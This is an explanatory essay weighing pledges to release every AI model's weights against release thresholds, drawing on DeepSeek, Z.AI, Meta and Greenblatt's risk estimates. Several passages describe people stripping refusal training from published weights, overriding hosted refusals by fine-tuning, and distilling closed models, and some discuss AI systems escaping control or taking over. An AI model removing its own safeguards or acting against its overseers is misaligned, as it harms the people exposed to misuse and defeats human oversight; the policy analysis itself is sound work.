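# Promising to release every AI model regardless of danger, and the case for release thresholds

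## What releasing a model means, and what a pledge to release every model commits a developer to

An AI developer releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the organisation, through a website, a programming interface or a file that anyone can download. Some developers and their supporters hold that developers should promise in advance to release every model, including the strongest, to anyone who wants it. Critics object that developers would be making this promise before anyone knows what the models can do, and that nobody can recall a model once its files are public. They propose release thresholds instead, which are rules set in advance that make release depend on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that make misuse or loss of control less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering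 its answers or limiting who may use it.

At present the choice rests mostly with each developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an advanced model is fit to publish. One company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one with minimal evaluation. More than a year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still found no consensus on how to manage the risks. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

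### Model weights

The files that a developer publishes or withholds contain numbers called weights. A model uses its weights in a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A large model has billions of weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense. They can run the model on their own or rented computers, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose so that it behaves differently.

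Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the people best placed to misuse a published frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) are those with resources. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered version online, where less skilled users can download it.

Many people call published models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. A fully open-source release would include the training data and code under a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with weights but no training code, and their licence restricts how they can be used. Such restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The relevant question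 about danger is therefore who holds the weights.

### Forms of release

Several arrangements exist between "open" and "closed" models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Four forms of release are enough to follow the dispute over pledges. They differ most in what the developer can do once people have started using the model.

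| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Retrain, restrict or delete the model | Learn how outsiders would use it |
| Restricted release | Selected users, or a wider group in stages | Choose the users, watch what they do, stop before the next stage | Foresee everything the general public would try |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Filter, monitor, ban users, patch the model for everyone, withdraw it | Take back answers already given, or catch every misuse |
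| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the files | Publish a corrected version, ask websites to delete the old one | Filter, monitor, patch or withdraw the copies that others hold |

A developer that only uses a model internally has not yet released it and keeps every option open, provided that nobody steals the weights. A thief would have the weights, just as someone who downloads a published model does, and the stolen model would probably be stronger, since closed models are on average more capable than published ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

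Restricted release lets a developer learn about a model's risks before it commits to full release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had been unsure whether people would use the model for phishing emails. It published a small version first and the full weights later, when it had seen no significant misuse. Z.AI instead expanded access to its GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Either company could have stopped partway. Restricted release is a weaker safeguard when the selected users receive the weights themselves, because the developer then depends on their honesty and computer security.

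With hosted access, the model runs on machines the developer controls, and users see only its answers. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI explained that the API would bring in money and that it seemed safer to begin with access it could adjust, since nobody could predict what people would do with the model. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes as the developer's ability to enforce its use policies, monitor use and revoke access.

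In the clearest example from OpenAI's comment, hackers linked to foreign governments were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations until OpenAI and Microsoft detected them and disrupted their activity. If the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. OpenAI earns money from hosted access and so has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. It is less clear how much the disruption achieved, because a group that loses one company's service can look for another model, and OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm it had averted.

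Attackers still get past the safeguards on hosted models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning it, where the service allows this. A rival can copy some of a model's capability without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, a practice known as black-box distillation. KrASIA, a business news outlet, describes accusations that Chinese laboratories have done this to Claude and ChatGPT.

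After an open-weight release, requests no longer all pass through the developer. Users can run a downloaded copy without the filters on the developer's website, and the developer receives no record of how they use it. Banning users' accounts does not stop them from running the model, because a downloaded copy does not require an account. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a fixed version, but each user decides whether to install it, whereas a host can change the model for everyone at once. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but users can often remove it.

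Withdrawing a released model fails for the same reason. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely. Deleting a model from large hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub hinders casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy, which may be in another country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

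Users benefit from the developer's loss of control over a released model. A hospital with its own copy can keep patient records on its premises, and a company that has built a product on the model does not have to worry that the developer will change it or switch it off.

### The unconditional release pledge

An unconditional release pledge is a commitment, made before a model exists, to release it to anyone, regardless of what tests show. A promise that lacks any of these three features is not an unconditional release pledge.

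"Every model" includes the strongest one. OpenAI has published the weights of Whisper and CLIP, two specialised models, while offering its flagship models only through its own services. A developer under the pledge could not keep back the weights of its flagship models in this way. "Anyone" means the developer cannot permanently restrict a model to a list of approved users, however many hospitals, universities or security firms are on it. "Whatever the tests show" rules out a release threshold. The developer may still test the model, publish the results and warn those at risk, but no result can change the decision to release.

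The tests in question look for capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built its reputation on open weights, named four areas in a policy of December 2026, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026):

- Cyberattack: the model finds flaws in software or helps someone break into computer systems.
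- Biological and chemical weapons: the model supplies expertise that an attacker lacks for making or using such a weapon.
- Mass manipulation: someone uses the model to deceive or pressure large numbers of people.
- Loss of human control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it.

The first three are mainly dangers of misuse, where it matters a lot who can obtain the model and what the developer can see. Loss of control is less closely tied to the form of release. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than a proprietary release does. They left it out of their list of risks that openness amplifies, but promised to add it if the evidence changes.

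A pledge can satisfy all three parts and still leave the release date open. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for additional safety tests. OpenAI published the weights the following month. A developer with an unconditional pledge could do the same if it had named no date. But the promise would mean little if the delay lasted until the model was obsolete, so a serious pledge also needs a time limit.

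### Weaker stances that resemble the pledge

People often mistake three other positions for this pledge. One is openness by default, under which a developer publishes its weights unless it finds a sufficient reason not to. DeepSeek takes this position, as it remains committed to open weights but sets safety conditions for its most capable models.

A developer may also predict that its future models will be open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open-source, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The conditions that DeepSeek published later that year may make this forecast less certain, but DeepSeek broke no promise by publishing them, because Liang had only said what he expected.

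Opposing government bans on open weights is a position on what the law should be, and it doesn't settle what a developer should do. KrASIA quotes a Hong Kong engineer who rejects a blanket ban but also recommends tiered controls on the riskiest frontier capabilities.

The example of an invented company, Halden AI, shows where these positions differ. Halden has built five models and published the weights of all five. A week before the sixth is due for release, Halden's testers fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and give it to a volunteer with no training in computer security, who uses it to break into a replica of a hospital network. No existing model or tool had got the volunteer that far, so the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do, looks high.

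If Halden has made the unconditional pledge, it can spend the week warning hospitals and can publish the test result, but it must release the model on Monday or break its word. If openness is only its default, the test result can justify an exception. Halden might keep the weights for now, offer a monitored hosted version, and reconsider release when hospitals have repaired their systems. If Halden has merely predicted that its models would be open, the prediction may turn out wrong, which is embarrassing but breaks no commitment, and the prediction doesn't help Halden decide what to do. If Halden has only said that governments should not ban open weights, that position doesn't commit it to releasing the model. It could withhold the model and still lobby against a law that would have required it to do so.

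Before the test, each of these versions of Halden had published all five of its models, so nobody could have told them apart by their conduct. A long record of open releases is therefore weak evidence of an unconditional pledge. It matters more whether the developer has said what it would do after a bad result.

### Promising access and promising weights

"We will release every model" does not specify a form of release, and the risk depends heavily on which form the developer means. A developer that gives everyone hosted access can watch for attempts to use the model to break into hospital networks, for example, and block the requests it recognises. If attacks begin anyway, it can tighten the filters for all users within hours. A developer that releases the weights can use what it learns from attacks to improve its next model, but it cannot change or recall the copies people have already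 downloaded.

The two mistakes are also unequal. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. If Halden holds back weights that would have been harmless, users lose the model's benefits during the delay. If it publishes weights that prove dangerous, the danger lasts for as long as the model remains useful to attackers and their targets remain exposed. Hosting the model limits how long the attacks can go on, because Halden can close the service, but a hospital that has already lost its records would still not get them back.

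Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model through the company's website or API does not authorise publication of its weights, because the service's filters do not necessarily accompany a copy that runs elsewhere (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

A promise of hosted access leaves unclear how much control the developer keeps. Banning an abusive user is hard to reconcile with offering access to "anyone", and a filter that blocks all help with computer intrusion would technically keep the promise while withholding the capability that the test revealed. Users must also keep trusting the developer, who can later raise the price, weaken the model or close the service. Once the weights are public, users no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, and many supporters of open weights want the stronger promise partly for that reason.

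## The case for promising to release every model

Between May and August 2026, the heads of three AI companies argued that the public should have broad access to frontier models. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek argued this to investors, Tang Jie of Z.AI to his staff, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in a published essay. All three favour more openness than most of their competitors do, but each kept the option of withholding a model.

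### What the developers have said

At a closed investor meeting on 20 May, Liang said that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open too, because he could see no benefit in closing them. In the Chinese transcript, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)* ("Full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), he also said that DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs on its own service and would not keep a better version for itself.

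The transcript spread online in July, and news outlets differ on how far they could verify it. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report for China's *National Business Daily*, wrote that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), on the technology news site Huxiu, opens with a warning from the editors that they had not checked the text against a recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Names and figures may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* mentions reports that the leak made Liang furious enough to pause a funding round. Those reports suggest the meeting was real, but they don't show that every sentence in the transcript is accurate.

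In the transcript, Liang said the strongest models would *kěnéng* be open, a word that can mean anything from "may" to "probably". The Standard printed "likely", and some Chinese summaries dropped the word. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations from the meeting, has a heading that says the strongest models will be open, although the quotation below it keeps the qualifier. Anyone who read only the heading would think Liang had made a promise, when he had only made a forecast.

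ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) never came up in the four hours, so Liang also didn't tell the investors what DeepSeek would do with a model that did badly in safety tests. That case matters most for an unconditional pledge, and the company's policy of December 2026 addressed it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reported that DeepSeek will publish frontier-level weights only if an assessment shows an adequate safety margin.

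In a July memo to staff seen by Bloomberg, Tang argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. His company, known in China as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download the model and build a business on it. He wanted to make frontier capabilities "as open and widely accessible as possible", wording that leaves room to withhold some models. He also said the company was founded on the principle of serving national strategic purposes, and Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced open models. If the government imposed such limits, Tang would have to choose between that principle and a promise to release models to anyone.

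In the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which appeared on 10 August, Zuckerberg proposes to give billions of people free or affordable access to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, through personal agents that work on their behalf. This is mainly a promise of access to a service. His only statement about weights is that Meta will resume releasing "some open source models soon". Meta published an open model that month but kept the larger model behind it closed. He also wants Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. He writes that Meta should adjust its strategy if people begin to use AI's help with biology or chemistry to cause harm.

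Liang therefore made a prediction about future models and described a current practice. Tang favors openness by default, and his company's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that this default leaves time for testing. Zuckerberg comes close to favoring broad access by default, subject to safety criteria, and he promises less about weights than the other two. No developer appears to have formally pledged to release every model unconditionally. The unconditional position is rarer than its critics imply, although some of the three men's reasons would support a firmer promise than any of them has made.

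### The danger of a few gatekeepers

The central argument for openness is that a few organisations with exclusive control of very powerful AI would be more dangerous than many people with access to it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which responded to a proposal that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their developers.

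Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. A regulator who demanded such a guarantee would force developers to offer the model only through a narrow, filtered service. The developers' own staff would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else would grow.

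Other people who want power would then try to get the full model. Rich companies and governments could train their own, while criminals and spies could steal one or bribe someone for a copy. Ambitious people could seek jobs in the companies and agencies that control access. People who couldn't afford to train a model and weren't willing to steal one would be left with the filtered service. Howard fears that such a large difference in power would end in violence or subjection.

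His argument applies to the case where AI becomes as powerful as its most worried critics expect, because exclusive control would then be most valuable. He concedes that licensing would do fairly little damage if AI progress stalls. Because the argument doesn't depend on AI being harmless, it directly challenges people who favour restriction on safety grounds.

One of Howard's premises is less plausible now than when he wrote. He estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could pay. But Liang told investors, who valued his company DeepSeek at about $52 billion in 2026, that it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that the training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If he is right, few organisations can get around restrictions by training their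 own model, so restrictions are less futile than Howard believed. But the concentration of power he feared is also worse, because the leading companies have fewer possible rivals.

Zuckerberg makes the same argument using the example of a superintelligent lawyer. Someone who had the only one could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, that advantage would disappear and courts might become fairer than they are today. He applies the reasoning to business and computer security, and then to AI itself. He argues that no single system could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict, and that many systems that check one another would be safer than one that its makers consider good. He says the most dangerous scenario for keeping control over AI is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

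The lawyer example works because equal help for both sides of a lawsuit leaves neither ahead. Some attacks do not work this way. When Zuckerberg made a similar case in a July 2024 letter, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender has to get lucky every time.

Equal access to a model also doesn't give people equal power, because those with more computers can run more copies of it. Zuckerberg relied on this inequality in 2024 when he argued that governments and large institutions would use their greater computing power to restrain bad actors. In the 2026 essay he still expects defenders to have more computing power, which can conflict with his wish for the balance of power to favour individuals. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed out to TIME that not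 all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states could use open models to strengthen their rule.

The argument about gatekeepers is stronger where it concerns dependence. According to Business Standard, the US government asked Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using some of its strongest models, and Anthropic briefly restricted access to those models. Those users could lose a tool because of their nationality, regardless of how they had used it. A government can pressure a company that hosts a model into cutting off customers, but it has no comparable way to switch off copies that people in other countries have already downloaded.

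### Defenders, researchers and the judgment that a model is too dangerous

Supporters of open release also argue that defenders need the tools that attackers have. A determined attacker may steal a model, trick a hosted one into helping, or use a similar model that somebody else has released. A restricted release can give defenders a head start, but only those the developer thinks to include. The developer will probably include large banks and government agencies, but may leave out a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Zuckerberg calls their systems the "long tail" and argues that they become secure only if ordinary people have strong security tools.

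Filters on a hosted model can hinder even defenders who have access to it. To repair a flaw, a defender often has to find it and show that it can be exploited, and requests for help with that work look much like an attacker's. With the weights, a security team can run the model without waiting for the developer to decide whether the team's work is legitimate. Meta's essay cites Hugging Face as a company that used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. The example shows that open models can be useful in an emergency, but a single case can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

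Outside researchers also have reason to want the weights. Howard cites AI and policy groups at Stanford and Princeton, who warned that a closed model's security flaws may go unnoticed until they cause harm if outsiders cannot examine the model. Researchers who use a hosted model depend on the developer for access, and the developer may change the model halfway through an experiment. A published model stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the work.

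Researchers' access to a model also affects who can judge a claim that it is too dangerous to release. A company that sells access to its model gains when fewer people can get an equivalent one for free. Zuckerberg suggested in his 2024 letter that this conflict of interest may be why closed developers warn about open models and lobby against them. OpenAI gave both revenue and caution as reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. Both reasons may have been sincere, but when safety and profit favor the same decision, it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more. Outsiders who can't test the model also have trouble checking the safety claim.

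Howard sees the same problem in government licensing. Influencing a board that decided who may build frontier models would be extremely valuable, and existing companies would have the money and expertise to do it.

Commercial interest can favour openness too. Zuckerberg attributed his support for it partly to Meta's long struggle with Apple, which controls what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue. If Meta's open models became an industry standard, no competitor could put Meta in that position again. Meta can also afford to give models away because it earns its money elsewhere. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in the 2026 essay and none of "advertising", which brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. An unconditional pledge would stop a company from using danger as an excuse to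 close a model, but it wouldn't stop one that profits from openness from overlooking a real danger.

### How DeepSeek can publish its models and still charge for them

Few companies could keep a promise of openness for long if they could make money from a model only by closing it. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek can make money while keeping its models open. It publishes its weights for free and charges for hosted access, at a price that lets newly bought machines pay for themselves in about ten months.

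李 and 温 quote him as saying that ten months corresponds to roughly a sixfold profit. Machines that earn back their cost in ten months bring in six times that cost over five years, the period over which he would write off Nvidia chips. The sixfold figure is revenue rather than profit, since DeepSeek still has to pay for staff and research out of it.

Another company could download the same weights and offer the model for less. Liang replies that running a large model cheaply takes a lot of engineering, which most companies will not or cannot do. He thought Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher than DeepSeek's. If a certain amount of work costs DeepSeek 1 unit in hardware, customers pay 6 units for it at current prices, so a rival can profitably undercut DeepSeek only if its own costs are below 6.

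| What DeepSeek charges | Rival whose costs are 3 | Rival whose costs are 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (ten-month payback) | Gains 3 at the same price, so it can undercut | Loses 14 at the same price |
| 100 | Gains 97 at the same price, so it can undercut | Gains 80 at the same price, so it can undercut |

Liang's argument depends on how much profit DeepSeek wants, as he explains using the rival with twenty times DeepSeek's costs. That rival could not compete if DeepSeek took a sixfold profit. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, the rival could undercut it, and openness would cost DeepSeek money.

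Liang's argument is weaker against a rival whose costs are only three times as high as DeepSeek's. That company could charge slightly less than DeepSeek and still profit, although it would need at least thirty months to recover the cost of its machines, and newer chips might make them obsolete first. "Several times higher" could describe a company that can profitably undercut DeepSeek or one that can't. Liang expects profits in the industry to fall to fourfold or threefold, which would make undercutting harder for everyone.

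Older figures support the sixfold estimate. ChinaTalk cites an analysis, published in February 2025, in which DeepSeek put its R1 model's daily revenue at $562,027 and the profit at 545 per cent. If that percentage is measured against costs, revenue was about six and a half times costs. However, both estimates come from DeepSeek, so neither independently confirms the other.

Liang also said that DeepSeek could charge more. Demand hardly changes with price at the current level, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. The company had instead cut the price of one model to a quarter, and he recalled that employees cheered in the company chat. DeepSeek can be open and still make a healthy profit on hosting partly because it doesn't try to earn as much as it could.

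This business argument is in tension with the argument about power. DeepSeek keeps its customers because other companies struggle to run its models cheaply, yet publishing weights disperses power only to the extent that others can run them. The two arguments are compatible if outsiders can run the models at a higher cost. Those outsiders would normally buy the service from DeepSeek, but they could leave if it raised its prices steeply or cut them off. Liang said he wanted others to succeed in running the models and worried only that they might do it badly.

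DeepSeek's profitable hosting doesn't yet cover its other costs. According to 虎嗅网, Liang thought that covering all of them, including research, would take annual revenue of about $1 billion, but he considered several hundred million dollars achievable in 2026. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight developers, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged it uncertain whether those developers' business strategies are viable in the long term. Going by Liang's figures, openness looks affordable for one unusually efficient company with patient owners. A developer that has higher costs or owes its investors a much larger return could not simply copy the approach.

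### Why supporters want a promise

As long as DeepSeek is content with a sixfold profit, it has little commercial reason to close its models. But if it built a model so far ahead of its competitors that customers would pay enough for a hundredfold profit, it would have a strong reason to close that model, which is also the one outsiders would most want. The temptation to close a model therefore grows with the model's strength, and a record of past releases offers little protection against it.

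Meta's history shows how a company that releases models by default can stop. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a manifesto for openness along with a Llama model that Meta described as the first open model to reach the frontier. Two years later he wrote that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models, which implies that it had stopped. Meta could change course because it had supported openness in general without committing to publish any particular future model.

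A promise would be worth most to people who build on a developer's models. A software company might, for example, have adapted the fifth model from Halden AI, the invented developer, for use in hospitals. Nobody can take that model away, but if Halden closes its sixth, the company must either keep using the old one or pay for a service whose price and rules Halden can change. A cautious company might foresee this and never build on Halden's models. Halden can't reassure such a company by deciding case by case, because nobody can decide today about a model that doesn't exist yet. A credible promise would reassure it and so gain Halden users.

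Liang gave a more general reason for a company to limit its own options. He thinks AI may eventually account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and that others would stop any company that tried to keep so much. In his account, a company that aims for 5 per cent of world output loses to one that would accept 1 per cent, which loses to one that would accept 0.1 per cent, and so on until the share is too small to sustain a company. A developer therefore needs some mechanism that limits how much it can take. Publishing a model's weights provides one for that model, because other hosts can offer it if the developer raises its price too far, but extending the limit to future models requires a promise.

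The company must also have something to lose by breaking the promise. Liang called the stability of his team the company's only core interest, and he described openness as part of the vision that holds the team together. If he is right, DeepSeek would risk losing the people it most needs by closing its models. But it has now taken outside money for the first time, which may create pressure to close them. One investor asked how Liang would balance research with the demands of public shareholders, and he answered that he expected to manage both. If that proved difficult, an explicit public promise would give employees and customers something definite to hold him to.

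Supporters also want a promise because it would keep the public's models equal to the developer's own. Howard fears that insiders will otherwise use a stronger model to build the next one and pull further ahead. DeepSeek partly achieves this equality by publishing the model it hosts. But Liang also said that DeepSeek builds its models primarily to help its own researchers develop the next ones, so staff may benefit from a new model before anyone else can download it. A pledge would keep that advantage short only if it set a deadline for releasing each model.

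A narrower promise could serve most of these purposes. A developer could promise never to close a model for commercial reasons but keep an exception for serious danger. The software company could accept a small risk that the exception would apply, and the developer would still have given up the option of closing a model just to raise its price.

The best defense of an unconditional pledge is that a company would use an exception for dangerous models to keep profitable ones closed. The models that are most profitable to close are likely to be the most capable, and these are also likely to score highest in tests for dangerous capabilities. The company could keep such a model closed without lying, by interpreting an ambiguous test result cautiously. Outsiders without the weights would find it hard to prove that the caution was excessive. A promise without exceptions doesn't leave that decision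 to the company.

Whether the promise is worth making depends on whether it is worse to withhold a safe model for selfish reasons or to release a dangerous one. Howard's essay supports openness, but it doesn't clearly support a promise made in advance. He wanted society to preserve its options while it learned more about AI, and he warned that it was far too early to commit to a single path. He was addressing regulators, but a developer also gives up options when it promises to publish the weights of models it hasn't built yet.

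## The case against a promise that ignores danger

Critics object that the pledge makes developers decide on release when they know least about the model. These critics can still support open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The critics object to a promise that also covers models with dangerous capabilities.

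### Deciding before the test

Halden AI, the hypothetical developer, got a bad test result a week before release, but under the pledge that result could not change its decision. The pledge kept Halden from using information that it could get just by running a test.

A small calculation shows what the value of such information depends on, though nobody knows its exact value. The calculation compares a developer that releases every model with one that tests each model and withholds those that fail. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

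| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of releasing a model | 1 |
| H | Harm from releasing a dangerous model | 10, 30 or 100 |
| p | Chance that a model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| s | Share of dangerous models that the test catches | 0.7 |
| f | Share of safe models that the test wrongly blocks | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of the test | 0.01 |

Catching a dangerous model avoids the harm but also gives up the benefit, for a net gain of H − B. This happens with probability p·s. Blocking a safe model loses B, which happens with probability (1 − p)·f. The developer pays c every time. On average, testing beats the pledge by:

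p·s·(H − B) − (1 − p)·f·B − c

| Harm from a dangerous model (H) | Average result of releasing everything | Average result of testing first | Advantage of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.18 | +1.18 |

Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 14 of them. It also wrongly fails 196 of the 980 safe ones, so only one in 15 of the models that fail is dangerous. If a dangerous model would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from releasing a failed model is about 0.67, which is less than the benefit of 1. The developer should release it, and has wasted money on the test. If a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is about 6.7, and the developer should withhold the model. Releasing every model and withholding those that fail the test are equally good policies when a dangerous model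 would do about 15.7 units of harm.

When H is 30, releasing everything does more good than harm on average, but testing first does better still. Supporters therefore can't defend the pledge just by showing that open releases have been beneficial overall.

The quality of the test matters too. When H is 10, even a test that caught every dangerous model would do worse than the pledge, because it would block too many safe ones. Halving the false alarms would make testing slightly better than the pledge. When H is 100, a test is worth running if it catches just over a tenth of the dangerous models.

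Supporters can reply that the calculation assumes an honest developer. A company that wants to keep a profitable model closed might treat an ambiguous result as a failure, which raises f. If H is 30 and the company blocks half of its safe models this way, testing does worse than the pledge by about 0.09. The calculation also leaves out the trust that a firm promise creates among people who build on the models. But if H is 100, the pledge is the better policy only if that trust is worth more than the whole benefit of a release. The dispute depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and how well tests can identify one.

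### Errors that nobody can correct

The calculation counts a wrongly blocked model as a total loss, which understates the value of testing. The developer can run better tests and publish the model later. If the delay reduces the benefit by a quarter, testing beats the pledge by about 0.07 even when H is only 10.

A developer that publishes a dangerous model has no comparable remedy. People commonly remove the safeguards from published models. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

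A pledge to release every model also means taking the risk again with each release. If each model independently has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, a developer that publishes ten has an 18 per cent chance of publishing at least one dangerous model. The chance for each model would probably rise as models became more capable.

Supporters reply that withholding a model can also do permanent harm. Releasing a useful medical model later can't help a patient who died while it was unavailable. If a few companies use exclusive models to entrench their power, publishing the weights afterwards may not weaken it.

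Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that publishing a dangerous model could reduce the risk of a larger catastrophe. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, and it worried most about biological weapons. Greenblatt asked whether publishing the weights of a model with that ability would be bad.

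Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. Most of this figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks published weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some deaths from worse pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to commit bioterrorism.

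Greenblatt values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the benefits of published weights exceed those of a hosted model by that much. On this basis alone, he would judge release harmful. But he also puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and such a takeover could kill most or all people. Published weights let outside safety researchers retrain a model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

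The reduction could be tiny. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in 80,000 would save as many lives in expectation as a year of such releases would take. Nobody can measure an effect that small or rule out an equally small effect in the opposite direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that published weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. One commenter on his post objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models.

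Greenblatt thought it quite plausible that some models of mid-2025 could already give amateurs significant help with weapons, but he conceded to supporters of openness that publishing such a model would probably do more good than harm. He advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against release. He wouldn't campaign for it either, because that would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit.

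His argument doesn't support an unconditional pledge. He expects publishing weights to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or once they can survive and copy themselves without human help. The case for publishing would also weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. A developer that had made the pledge would have to keep publishing in all these cases.

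### Whether a developer would still test

Greenblatt also thinks it would be unacceptable for a company to publish such models without seriously testing them for weapons risks. Critics doubt that a developer under the pledge would run these tests. They take money and staff time, which are easier to justify when the result will affect a decision. A developer that will release the model anyway may prefer not to know, because a record of the danger would embarrass it if someone later misused the model.

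Supporters can point to other reasons for testing. Halden had to test its model before it could tell hospitals which flaws to repair. Customers may ask for results, and a developer needs tests to find out whether its refusal training works. Outsiders can also test a published model more freely than a hosted one, although they can do so only after the release.

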